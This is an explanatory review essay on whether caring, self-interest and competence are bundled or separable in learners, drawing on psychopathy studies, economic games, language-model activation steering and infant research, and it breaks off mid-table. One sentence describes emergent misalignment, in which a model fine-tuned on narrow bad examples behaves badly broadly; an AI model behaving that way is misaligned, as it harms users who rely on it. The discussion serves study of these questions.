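# Prosocial and self-interested dispositions in learned agents: bundled or separable?

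## What it means for caring, self-interest and ability to be bundled or separable

An agent that learns, whether a child, an adult or a computer program, can become better at reaching goals, more inclined to benefit others, or more inclined to pursue its own advantage. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have each asked, mostly without reference to one another, whether these changes occur together. If they are bundled, training an agent to be more capable will also make it kinder, or perhaps more selfish, even if no one intended either. If they are separable, an agent's ability does not determine whose interests it will serve, and its care for others must come from something else.

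The evidence comes from people with psychopathy, children, surveys of the general population, arguments about agents that learn from reward, and language models (the programs behind chatbots), whose internal workings researchers can alter directly. These fields use the same words to mean different things, so the definitions come first.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A *prosocial disposition* is a lasting tendency to act for the benefit of others, even when the agent loses something by it. A *self-interested disposition* is a lasting tendency to act for one's own gain. *Competence* is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. A *warm manner* is a friendly, sympathetic way of speaking, whether or not the speaker acts for the other person's good.

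Other writers define these terms differently or leave them undefined. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2022), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed eleven years of articles in four psychology journals and found that only 70 of 273 articles on the subject defined their central term. The definitions differ mainly over whether intention or consequence makes an act prosocial. Someone who prays in private for a sick friend acts prosocially on the first view but probably not on the second. An employee who flatters the boss to win a promotion acts prosocially on both, since the employee means to make the boss feel good and succeeds.

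Someone who compliments their boss only to win a promotion does not have a prosocial disposition as defined here. The compliments would stop if the promotion were no longer available, so the flatterer was not acting for the boss's benefit. This suggests testing for a prosocial disposition by removing whatever the helper stands to gain and seeing whether the helping continues.

The flatterer also shows why a warm manner needs a separate name. A swindler typically has a warm manner and considerable competence but no prosocial disposition towards the victim, while a curt surgeon may have the disposition and the competence without the manner. Someone who judges only by tone will misjudge both, and this mistake is easy to make with language models because most users see only their text. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports that when a model's internal activity was altered to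 make it more altruistic, its altruistic talk and its choices sometimes diverged. Someone who judges only by results can mistake a lack of competence for a lack of prosocial disposition, because a clumsy volunteer who achieves nothing looks much like someone who never tried.

Care and self-interest can both be strong or both be weak in the same person. An ambitious person can give generously, and an apathetic one can want little for themselves or anyone else.

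Empathy can also be divided into *cognitive empathy*, which is working out what another person feels or thinks, and *affective empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. *Concern* for the other's welfare is different from both, and some studies measure it separately. Cognitive empathy is a kind of competence, and the swindler depends on it. Two labels from clinical and personality research also come up often. *Callous-unemotional traits*, measured in children, are low guilt, low concern for others and shallow feeling. The *Dark Triad* is Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists measure together by questionnaire.

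### What "bundled" can mean

Two dispositions are *bundled* if changing one reliably changes the other, and *separable* if one can change without the other changing. Researchers can seldom test this directly. Instead, they usually report one of three findings, all of which people loosely describe as two traits "going together".

The traits may correlate across individuals, so that people who score high on one tend to score high on the other. A survey can establish this, but it reveals little about what would happen if someone's score on one trait changed. A correlation also allows more exceptions than readers might expect. If two traits are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, which is large for personality research, one person in three will still be above average on one trait and below average on the other.

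Alternatively, the same training may produce both traits. Medical schools turn out graduates who know anatomy and can talk to patients, but a school that dropped its communication classes would still produce graduates who know anatomy. We have to compare training programmes to find out whether two traits come from the same part of the training or from separate parts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) suggests, but does not test, that some chatbots are generous because developers train them with human feedback that favours cooperative behaviour. If this is right, a developer who rewarded something else could get an equally able model without the generosity.

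Finally, the same internal change, such as an injury, a drug, or an edit to a model's activity, may shift both traits. This comes closest to the definition of bundled, though one such change does not show that every change to one trait would shift the other.

Two traits can be correlated across a population even if one can be changed in an individual without affecting the other. For example, prosperous homes might foster both ambition and generosity in children, but a drug that reduced an adult's ambition might leave their generosity unchanged.

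### Dissociation, single and double

Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, have argued for decades about how to infer separate abilities from patterns of damage. Their basic tool is the single dissociation, in which ability A is impaired while ability B is intact. A *double dissociation* adds a second case in which B is impaired and A is intact. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, give language as the standard example: injury to one brain region (Broca's area) impairs speech production, and injury to another (Wernicke's area) impairs speech comprehension.

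The philosopher Martin Davies explains the reasoning in *Double Dissociation* (2010) through two patients with memory disorders. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat a string of six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the prevailing view at the time, that new memories reached the long-term store through the short-term one. On that view, the surgery had damaged whatever else the long-term store required. After a head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned new material normally. Such a case could not occur if new memories had to pass through short-term memory, and the psychologist Tim Shallice called it theoretically impossible when he first heard of it.

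HM's case alone could not have shown that two abilities are separable, because a single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words. The same problem applies to care and competence. If a change leaves an agent earning as much for itself as before but giving less to others, giving may just have been easier to disrupt.

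Two patients with opposite strengths can still have damage to the same single system. Suppose patient A, mildly injured, scores 95 on task one and 70 on task two, while patient B, badly injured, scores 20 and 40. Each patient does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation, but A outscores B on both. A single system could produce these scores if performance on task one withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task two declines steadily. Davies reports from Shallice's work that ruling this out requires a cross-over between the patients, in which A outscores B on task one and B outscores A on task two.

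Association is even weaker evidence. Two impairments may occur together because the brain regions responsible are adjacent and one injury usually damages both. So even a strong correlation does not refute separability. It describes how traits have occurred together under the injuries, upbringings or training methods so far, and one clear pair of opposite cases outweighs it. A correlation of zero does not prove separability either, because opposing influences can cancel out.

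A serious objection is that a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities depend on separate systems. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, yet nobody concludes that the body digests the two foods in separate systems. Similarly, a blister may stop one athlete from throwing the javelin but not the shot, and another athlete from throwing the shot but not the javelin, even though both sports use the same arm and hand. *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can emerge in distributed systems, including artificial neural networks, that contain no separable components in the strong sense. Davies accepts the logical point but replies that separate systems were only ever inferred as the best explanation of a double dissociation, as elsewhere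 in science.

The objection defeats the inference from a double dissociation to separate machinery. This matters less for caring and ability than it may seem, because "separable", as defined above, requires only that one disposition can change while the other stays the same. The javelin thrower's blister meets that requirement. Claiming that a brain or a network has a "care module" would require more evidence than the dissociation supplies.

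Ramminger and colleagues list another complaint, that injury data are not experimental because nobody chose where the lesion went. Researchers who work on language models can choose where to make one.

### Why a gift cannot tell care from lack of self-interest

Economists measure generosity with the *dictator game*. One player, the dictator, receives 100 units and decides how many to give to a second player, who starts with nothing and has no say. There is no later round, so fear of retaliation or hope of a return favour should not affect the decision.

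Suppose the dictator's satisfaction with an outcome is

a·ln(kept) + b·ln(given)

where a is the weight on the dictator's own payoff, b the weight on the other player's, and ln the natural logarithm, which makes each further unit matter a little less than the one before. If the dictator gives x, the best x is the point at which one more unit given adds as much as it takes away: b/x = a/(100 − x). Solving for x yields a gift of 100·b/(a + b).

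With self-interest a = 3 and care b = 1, the dictator gives 25. Halving self-interest to a = 1.5 raises the gift to 40. Doubling care to b = 2 instead, with a still at 3, also raises it to 40. Only the second change makes the agent care more about others, but from the gift alone an observer can work out the ratio of b to a and nothing else.

The starting figures are not far from real behaviour. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 students divide tokens with an anonymous partner. When a token was worth the same to both players, the students gave away about 23% on average, but individuals varied widely. Forty students kept everything in every decision, and 25 always equalised the two payoffs. Andreoni and Miller also varied the price of giving, making a token worth up to four times as much to one player as to the other. This shows how a person trades one payoff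 against the other at different prices, but the trade-off is still relative. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes one parameter in their fitted utility function as the extent to which dictators (the players dividing the tokens) care about their own money more than about the recipient's.

In the standard game the total is fixed, so every unit given also narrows the gap between the players, and altruism can't be told apart from a dislike of inequality. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) separates the two by drawing both players' payoffs at random from one to five. A person might then choose between three units each and three for themselves with five for the other player. The second option helps the other player at no loss to the chooser but creates a gap, so an altruist would take it and someone who only wanted equality would not. Most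 people put a positive weight on a stranger's payoff and about nine times as much on their own. The model still doesn't determine the absolute size of these weights, because it divides them all by a number for how randomly the person chooses, and doubling both the weights and that number leaves every prediction unchanged.

To distinguish more care from less self-interest, an experimenter needs tasks in which only one of the two weights affects behavior. When an agent earns only for itself, nobody else's payoff is at stake and b drops out. When it helps someone else without reducing its own payoff, a drops out. Suppose that in either task, each unit takes effort that the agent minds by 0.05 more than the last. The agent then stops at a/0.05 units when working for itself and b/0.05 units when working for someone else.

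| Agent | a | b | Gift in the dictator game | Units earned alone | Units produced for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 25 | 60 | 20 |
| Self-interest halved | 1.5 | 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Care doubled | 3 | 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The two agents with identical gifts now look quite different. If helping takes no effort either, the task distinguishes less finely between agents, because any agent with b above zero will help as much as it can. It still detects indifference and ill will, and ill will is a realistic possibility. When Andreoni and Miller's subjects had the chance to lower both players' payoffs, 23% showed preferences that were not simply for more money for everyone.

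Low earnings may reflect low skill rather than weak self-interest, and an agent that doesn't care about others may look the same as one that could not work out how to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated failures to cooperate from failures of competence by automating one side of the exchange at a time, in a task where language models could help at no loss to themselves.

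### Games in which everyone chooses

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time. In Li and Shirado's version, each starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the other player, who receives double. Each player ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300. A player always ends with 100 more points by keeping than by giving, whatever the other does, but if both keep, each ends with half of what they would have had if both had given.

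The *public goods game* extends the problem to a group. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them into a common pool; the experimenter doubles the pool and shares it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. The payoffs run as follows:

- If all four contribute, each ends with 200.
- If nobody contributes, each stays at 100.
- A lone contributor ends with 50, and the other three with 150 each.
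- If three contribute and one keeps, the contributors end with 150 each and the one who kept with 250.

Some versions let players contribute part of their money. In the example in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four players start with $20 each, contribute half, and end with $30 each. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the general rule that a player who starts with e and contributes c ends with e − c + m × (the sum of all contributions), where m is the return to each player on every point in the pool. The dilemma exists whenever m is less than 1 but more than 1 divided by the number of players. With four players and a doubled pool, m is 0.5, so each point contributed leaves the contributor half a point worse off and gives the other three players a total of 1.5 points.

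These games also measure the ratio of an agent's concern for others to its concern for itself. An agent that simply adds up payoffs, weighting its own by a and everyone else's by b, will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if b is more than half of a, and contribute to the public good if b is more than a third of a. By this rule, a person with the nine-to-one weighting that Stanley and colleagues found typical would keep everything in both games. If such a person cooperates anyway, some other motive must be involved, such as a norm of fairness or a wish not to exploit people who are expected to cooperate. When rounds are repeated, even a purely self-interested player may cooperate now to keep others cooperating later. Cooperation in these games is therefore weaker evidence of a prosocial disposition than helping that doesn't reduce the helper's own payoff.

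### How a language model is made, and how researchers steer one

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict human text. The model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the true continuation more probable. Human writing includes the voices of both generous and dishonest people, and a model at this stage can continue in either. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, typically helpful answers to requests. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then produces its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether the answer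 to a sum is right. Developers rely heavily on automatic checks to produce *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A model could acquire care and competence at any of these stages, together or separately. Human raters may reward kindness, whereas a program that checks sums rewards only correct answers. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. The best known is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to behave badly in a broad range of situations.

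*Steering* leaves the weights alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a list of several thousand numbers, its internal activity at that point. Researchers collect the activity for responses that show some trait and for responses that lack it, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activity on trait-showing responses) − (mean activity on trait-lacking responses)

The result, v, is a *trait direction*. To steer, they add it to the activity h while the model is writing:

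new h = h + β·v

Here β sets the strength, and a negative β pushes the model away from the trait. If the activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, means of (2, 5) and (1, 1) would give v = (1, 4), and a β of 0.5 would add (0.5, 2) at every step. Sun and Zhang obtained their two sets of responses by giving a model the same 50 moral dilemmas both with instructions that encouraged altruism and with instructions that discouraged it. Because the dilemmas are the same in both sets, activity caused by their topics largely cancels in the subtraction.

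The method relies on the hypothesis that a network represents high-level concepts as directions of this kind. Finding a direction that separates two sets of responses shows a correlation inside the model, but the direction may not drive behaviour. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work on the "Big Five" personality traits in which directions detected a trait well but steered it less well.

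To find a trait direction, researchers must also choose the trait in advance and produce examples of it. A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without requiring either. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the model's activity as a sum of components from a very large set, under a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero at any moment. Each component, or *feature*, has its own direction. Many features respond to a recognisable idea, which researchers identify afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. They can then turn a feature up or down just as they would a trait direction.

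Unlike neuropsychologists, researchers who steer a model can make a reversible change of a chosen size and use the unsteered model as the control. They can look for a double dissociation by seeking one direction that changes giving but not solo earning, and another that changes solo earning but not giving. The difficulty is choosing the steering strength. Sun and Zhang found that at extreme strengths the model's answers became incoherent and its stated reasoning no longer matched its final choice. A larger gift from a model in that condition may reflect lost competence rather than greater care, which is a good reason to run the solo earning task at the same strength.

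## Psychopathy: understanding others without caring about them

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. Clinicians have long described people with the disorder as good at reading others and willing to exploit what they learn. If that is accurate, people with psychopathy lack care for others but still understand them and pursue personal gain, which is one half of a double dissociation.

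In prisons, assessors usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). They score 20 items from 0 to 2, and the common threshold for diagnosis is a total of 30 out of 40. Half of the checklist covers interpersonal and emotional traits such as lying, manipulation and lack of empathy, and the other half covers an irresponsible, impulsive and antisocial lifestyle (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023, *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*). Estimates of prevalence range from about 1% to 4.5% among adults and from 10% to 35% among offenders. Because the traits vary by degree in everyone, many researchers instead give questionnaires to students and other volunteers, most of whom would score well below the threshold.

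Lack of empathy is one of the 20 items, so high scorers care little about other people partly by definition. Asking what else they lack is more informative.

### Is the understanding intact?

According to the classic account, psychopathy removes affective empathy and leaves cognitive empathy intact. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, cite the psychologists James Blair and Robert Hare among its proponents, and note that the charm and manipulative skill of psychopathic people seem to support it. They also describe a 2004 study that complicates the account, in which Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam gave offenders stories about a character who commits a faux pas. Offenders with psychopathy recognised and understood the blunders as well as a matched control group did, but were worse at understanding how people felt afterwards. Their cognitive empathy was therefore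 partly impaired, in understanding what people feel rather than what they think.

The largest test of the classic account pools 477 records covering 142,692 people. In *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022) measured how far groups high in psychopathy and antisocial groups each differed from others in empathy. They report each difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely individuals vary around the average.

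| Group | Gap in cognitive empathy | Gap in affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| High in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial | −0.43 | −0.11 |

Contrary to the classic account, people high in psychopathy are on average worse at working out what others think or feel (cognitive empathy), but this gap is only about half as large as the gap in sharing others' feelings (affective empathy). The high-psychopathy and comparison groups overlap a great deal on both. If scores follow a bell curve, 34% of people in the high-psychopathy groups score above the comparison group's average on affective empathy, and 41% do on cognitive empathy.

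In the table, the psychopathic groups do better than the antisocial groups on cognitive empathy and worse on affective empathy, which is the crossover that Shallice required for a double dissociation. This is weaker evidence than two patients taking the same two tests would provide, because the figures come from many studies with different measures and most people diagnosed with psychopathy are also antisocial.

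The difference between understanding others and caring about them is clearer when psychopathy is compared with autism. Lockwood and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, tested 110 adults from the general population. Those with more psychopathic traits tended to share others' feelings less, while those with more autistic traits tended to have more difficulty working out what others were thinking. *Feeling, caring, knowing* reports a similar split between boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism.

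Song and colleagues included only tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out other people's beliefs, intentions and emotions, that had right and wrong answers. Across 42 studies and 7,463 people, higher psychopathy was associated with slightly worse performance, with a correlation of −0.126. This corresponds to a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, very close to the 0.22 that Campos and colleagues report. The correlation did not differ reliably between tests about thoughts (−0.146) and tests about emotions (−0.118), which counts against saving the classic account by confining the deficit to emotions. In samples from prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107, with a margin of error that includes zero. This result is the best remaining evidence for intact understanding in the clinical group, but the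 correlation does not differ reliably from the −0.170 in community samples.

Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) pose a more radical challenge in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* They reviewed 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with the PCL scales and found that only 182 of 1,672 reported effects (10.89%) were statistically significant. They conclude that there is little evidence that psychopathic people differ from others in empathy, including affective empathy. They counted significant results instead of averaging effects because more than a third of the studies omitted statistics that a meta-analysis needs.

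Counting significant results can hide a small effect. Suppose ten studies of 80 people each find a correlation of exactly −0.126. None of the ten is significant alone, but the pooled data from all 800 people leave almost no doubt that the correlation is real. Larsen and colleagues reply that studies with high statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect, produced proportionally more null results than studies with low power, which is the opposite of what a hidden effect should produce. But power depends on the size of the effect. Song and colleagues calculate that detecting a correlation of −0.126 four times out of five takes about 388 participants, and the 66 studies average 87. The review is therefore evidence against the large, general absence of empathy that courts sometimes infer from a high score, but it provides little evidence about a deficit of a quarter of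 a standard deviation. Many of its tests also measure whether people can name the emotion in a face or a video, not whether they care about it.

Averages over a whole checklist can also conceal differences between its parts. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, describes a survey of 300 adults by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards of the Australian National University. They split psychopathy into egocentricity, callousness and antisociality, and measured affective empathy, cognitive empathy and concern separately. When they analysed all the measures together:

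- Egocentricity went only with less concern.
- Callousness went with less concern and much less sharing of feelings.
- Antisociality went only with less cognitive empathy.

The last two results match the cross-over in Campos and colleagues' figures. Empathy scores accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness and 8% of the variation in antisociality. The 58% is inflated because questionnaires on callousness and sympathy contain much the same questions.

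Exceptions to the general trend run in both directions. Adults who described themselves as more callous did better on a test of understanding others' thoughts and intentions, according to *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising* (Eric Dolan, 2025). *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people and found that Machiavellianism, the Dark Triad trait associated with manipulation, correlated at −0.089 with cognitive empathy and −0.291 with affective empathy. Narcissism had no significant link to cognitive empathy and a weak negative one to affective empathy (−0.134). Psychopathy had the strongest negative link to affective empathy, at −0.347.

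### Having an ability and using it unprompted

In Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis of 15,016 people, psychopathy correlated at −0.22 with self-reported perspective-taking, nearly twice the figure Song and colleagues obtained from tests. On the questionnaire, people report how readily they adopt another's point of view. Shukla and Upadhyay cite earlier evidence that such answers reflect the motivation to empathise more than the skill. Perhaps people high in psychopathy can take another's perspective but usually aren't motivated to do so.

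*Psychopaths' disregard for others is not automatic* (Hathaway, 2018) describes a test of this idea by Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers of Yale University. They recruited men from high-security prisons and showed them a room on a screen, with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall. Each man had to judge how many dots he could see or how many the figure could see. On some trials the two numbers differed because some dots were behind the figure.

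Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure's view differs, even though the figure is irrelevant to the task. Psychologists call this *altercentric interference* and commonly take it as a sign that people register others' viewpoints without meaning to. In Drayton and colleagues' experiment, people with higher PCL-R scores showed less of this interference. High scorers could accurately report the figure's view when asked to, and their own view interfered as much as it did for other participants. Among the high scorers, those with the least altercentric interference were more likely to have assault convictions. Baskin-Sommers concludes that psychopathic people can consider others' thoughts, but only when this serves a specific goal.

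Psychologists disagree about whether the dot task measures perspective-taking. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing* reports that an arrow, and even a two-coloured block, also produced interference. However, a human figure produced the most, and its effect was the only one that correlated with self-reported empathy. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* argues from tests of adults, schoolchildren and newly sighted children that nobody adopts the figure's view automatically. If the figure works partly as a pointer, the prisoners may simply have been better at ignoring a distraction. Baskin-Sommers and the psychologist Joseph Newman have argued that psychopathy involves difficulty in shifting attention from a current goal to anything outside it. On that reading, the experiment shows something about attention in general, and other people's viewpoints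 are one of many things that don't distract psychopathic people from a goal.

Brain imaging suggests a similar gap between ability and habit in affective empathy. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while they watched films of hands touching affectionately, hurting one another or pushing one another away. The men watched the films again after being told to feel with the people in them. They then experienced similar touches themselves, so that the researchers could identify the brain regions that respond to a person's own experience. Those regions responded less in the offenders than in the other men during the first viewing, but most of the difference disappeared during the second.

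Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, question this result because participants told to empathise might increase their intellectual appreciation of someone's pain without feeling more. So they showed 67 people on probation or parole a broader set of unpleasant pictures and asked them to watch naturally, or to raise or lower whatever emotion the pictures evoked, without advising them how. In the natural condition, the 15 participants with PCL-R scores of 30 or more showed less activity in most of the regions involved in emotion. When asked to increase their response, all groups showed more activity in several of those regions, and participants' ratings of their own feelings rose too. With only 15 people in the high-scoring group, the study could easily have missed a modest remaining deficit.

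Instructions may be less effective at normalizing how people with psychopathy respond to imagining someone else's pain. Decety and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of them above the PCL-R threshold, as they looked at pictures of bodily injuries. The high scorers' brains responded typically when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but atypically when they imagined it happening to another person. This conflicts with Meffert and colleagues' result, though Decety's participants were asked to imagine another person's pain, while Meffert's were asked to try to feel it.

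All of this evidence is neural, and participants did not have to give anything up for the person in the picture, so it does not show whether they would act kindly. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes studies in which psychopathic participants judged others' emotions as accurately as controls while their brain activity differed. Since brain activity and behaviour do not always match, similar activity in the two groups after an instruction does not establish that they feel equal concern.

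Still, being able to empathize when asked, without habitually doing so, does not amount to a prosocial disposition. If Drayton's and Meffert's results hold up, they separate understanding from care more clearly than the classic account did, because even people who seldom share others' feelings would be able to do so.

### Is the self-interest intact?

Many people with psychopathy serve their own interests badly. Shane and Groat note that the average imprisoned psychopath has been convicted of five serious crimes by the age of 40. Such people therefore contrast less neatly with caring people than someone who ignored others and reliably served himself would.

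One explanation is that people with psychopathy learn poorly from punishment. In 2004 Blair and colleagues showed participants eight numbers in random order, ten times each. Pressing a key gained points for four of the numbers and lost points for the other four, in amounts of 1, 700, 1,400 and 2,000. Participants with psychopathy learned to press for the winning numbers as well as controls did, and responded normally to the size of the reward. But they kept pressing for losing numbers more often, and larger losses did not reduce their errors as they did for controls.

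The participants evidently wanted the points, since they worked for the rewards, but they could not use losses to guide their choices. They were bad at serving their own interests, not less self-interested. This difficulty in learning from losses may also contribute to their lack of care for others, because children learn to stop hurting others partly through rejection and reprimand.

Impulsivity has a similar effect. People high in psychopathy do somewhat worse on laboratory tests of *executive function* (the mental control used to plan and hold back responses). These deficits are mainly associated with impulsive and antisocial traits. Boldness, which combines social confidence with calm under stress and which some questionnaires count as part of psychopathy, is not associated with these deficits and may be associated with better task switching. Campos and colleagues found almost no correlation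 between boldness and cognitive empathy (0.03), whereas callous and unemotional traits correlated at about −0.26 with cognitive empathy and between −0.34 and −0.46 with affective empathy.

This gives some substance to the idea of the "successful" psychopath, who is cold but has no criminal record. Mullins-Nelson, Salekin and Leistico, in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Perspective-Taking Ability in a Community Sample*, examined perspective-taking and compassion outside prison with that idea in mind. A person who was callous and bold but not impulsive would care little about others, yet would understand them normally and have good self-control. However, researchers dispute whether boldness is part of psychopathy, and Song and colleagues cite some who doubt its relevance. If it is not part of psychopathy, the successful psychopath is a callous person who happens to have good self-control, and the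 definition of the disorder no longer explains the success.

General intelligence is a broader measure of competence, and in the general population it has almost no correlation with these traits. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) pooled 48 samples and found no consistent relation between intelligence and any of the three traits. A later meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) put the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy at −0.07. At that strength, a person of above-average intelligence has a 52% chance of being below average in psychopathy, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

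There is much less direct evidence about the strength of self-interest. Dolan (2025), in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, reports that people higher in psychopathic traits were less willing to punish unfair behaviour, especially at a cost to themselves, and that self-interest explained this better than a failure to recognise the injustice. The result does show that people can recognise unfairness without acting on it. But whether someone pays to punish a person who has cheated a third party depends both on how much they value their own money and on how much they care about the victim or fairness, so this measure has the same weakness as the dictator game. A person who values money normally and does not care about the victim will also decline to pay.

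A better design measures concern for others and concern for oneself separately. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025) tested how far patients with dementia avoided harming others and how far they avoided harming themselves. Patients with higher psychopathy ratings were less averse to harming others (slope −0.0083, p = 0.005). They also tended to be less averse to harming themselves, but this link fell just short of significance (slope −0.0063, p = 0.06). Each slope had a standard error of about 0.003, so the two are too close to establish a selective loss of care for others. Callous and unemotional traits in particular were associated with less aversion to both kinds of harm. In these patients, at least, indifference to others may have come with some indifference to themselves.

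### The case for a common core

Unpleasant traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, spitefulness, sadism and entitlement overlap. *The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) proposes that one general disposition, called D, lies behind them all, much as a general factor of intelligence lies behind scores on different mental tests. A person high in D pursues their own gain while ignoring, accepting or seeking harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. In questionnaires on nine such traits, one general factor accounted for much of what the traits had in common.

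D provides the most direct argument for bundling in research on adult personality, because its definition combines strong self-interest with weak care for others. If both came from one source, reducing a person's selfishness should also make them more caring.

But questionnaires of this kind mostly ask about conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. Suppose one statement is "I would hurt someone to get ahead", where getting ahead brings a gain of 2 and does harm of 5. A person who weights their own payoff by a and the other person's by b will agree if 2a is greater than 5b. Someone with a = 1 and b = 1 disagrees. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0.2 agrees, because they hardly care about the victim. Someone with a = 3 and b = 1 also agrees, although they care about the victim as much as the person who disagreed. A hundred such statements would correlate strongly and yield a large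 general factor even if a and b varied independently across people, but that factor would measure the ratio of a to b.

Goodhew and Edwards found that egocentricity is associated with low concern and nothing else. This finding is ambiguous in the same way. Bundling predicts it, but we should also expect it if people who agree that they put themselves first are thereby reporting that they put others second.

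Some evidence suggests that the core cannot be simply a lack of empathy. *Study uncovers the unique links between dark triad traits and specific empathic deficits* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study of 301 people, 262 of them women, that compared a model with a shared core of low empathy against one that treated the three Dark Triad traits separately. The separate model fitted better. Shukla and Upadhyay's figures are consistent with this, since narcissism has a far weaker link to affective empathy than psychopathy does. Sadism is even harder to describe as a lack of empathy, because a sadist enjoys others' suffering. In the formula above, that requires a negative b, which self-interest alone cannot produce. People can therefore reach a high D score with quite different combinations of motives. This does not refute D, because D is defined by how people trade their own gain against others' harm,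 not by empathy.

### Prisoners, questionnaires and cause

A graded difference supports a more modest conclusion than the classic account drew. Both kinds of empathy tend to be lower in psychopathy, so the averages do not show one changing while the other stays the same. But the groups overlap enough that many people in the high-psychopathy groups read others better than average, and this ability did not make them caring. This refutes the idea that understanding other people reliably produces concern for them.

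The measured deficit in understanding depends on who takes part in the study. Suppose half of all uncaring people understand others well and half understand them poorly, as in the rest of the population. If 20% of those with poor understanding and 5% of those with good understanding end up in prison, four in five uncaring prisoners will understand others poorly. A researcher who compared them with volunteers from outside prison would find a deficit, but only because uncaring people with poor understanding were more likely to be imprisoned. Comparing them with other prisoners reduces this problem but still leaves out people who were never convicted. Studies also commonly exclude anyone with an IQ below 70, as Shane and Groat did, which removes some of the people in whom low ability and low concern might occur together.

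Community samples avoid the bias of recruiting only from prisons but rely heavily on self-report. Petrova notes that people with strong psychopathic traits may lack insight into themselves or try to look good. If they exaggerate their empathy, questionnaires underestimate the deficit. But someone proud of being tough may understate how much they feel. Tests of theory of mind avoid both errors but don't measure concern, and few of these studies gave participants a chance to help someone without giving anything up.

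Nearly all the evidence is also cross-sectional. Researchers measured each person once, so they can't tell whether a lack of empathy leads to psychopathic behaviour or years of exploiting people wear empathy down. The dementia research comes closest to showing a change within one person, but nobody tested the patients' harm aversion before they fell ill. To separate cause from consequence, researchers would need to follow people from an age when concern and self-interest are still developing.

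## How concern and drive develop in children

Babies seek milk and warmth from birth, but psychologists' estimates of when concern for others first appears differ by more than a year. The age matters because it limits what concern could develop from. A three-month-old knows no rules about kindness and has little idea of what other people think, so concern at that age would have to come from something simpler. If concern first appears at 18 months, it could come from understanding, upbringing or the enjoyment of pleasing a parent.

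### From a worried face to a shared sweet

The psychologist Martin Hoffman held that babies in their first year cannot tell another person's distress from their own. On this view, a baby who cries when another baby cries is simply upset, and concern for others does not begin until the second year. Maayan Davidov, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues rejected this view in *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013), arguing that a baby can feel concern without being able to reflect on itself.

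Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Caring babies* by following 165 infants from the Jerusalem area. At each visit the experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, and the infant watched a video of a crying baby. Coders rated concern from 0 to 3, looking for a sad or furrowed face directed at the victim, sympathetic sounds, and leaning or reaching towards her.

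| Age | Average concern (0–3) | Infants who tried to help or comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.63 | none |
| 6 months | 1.02 | none |
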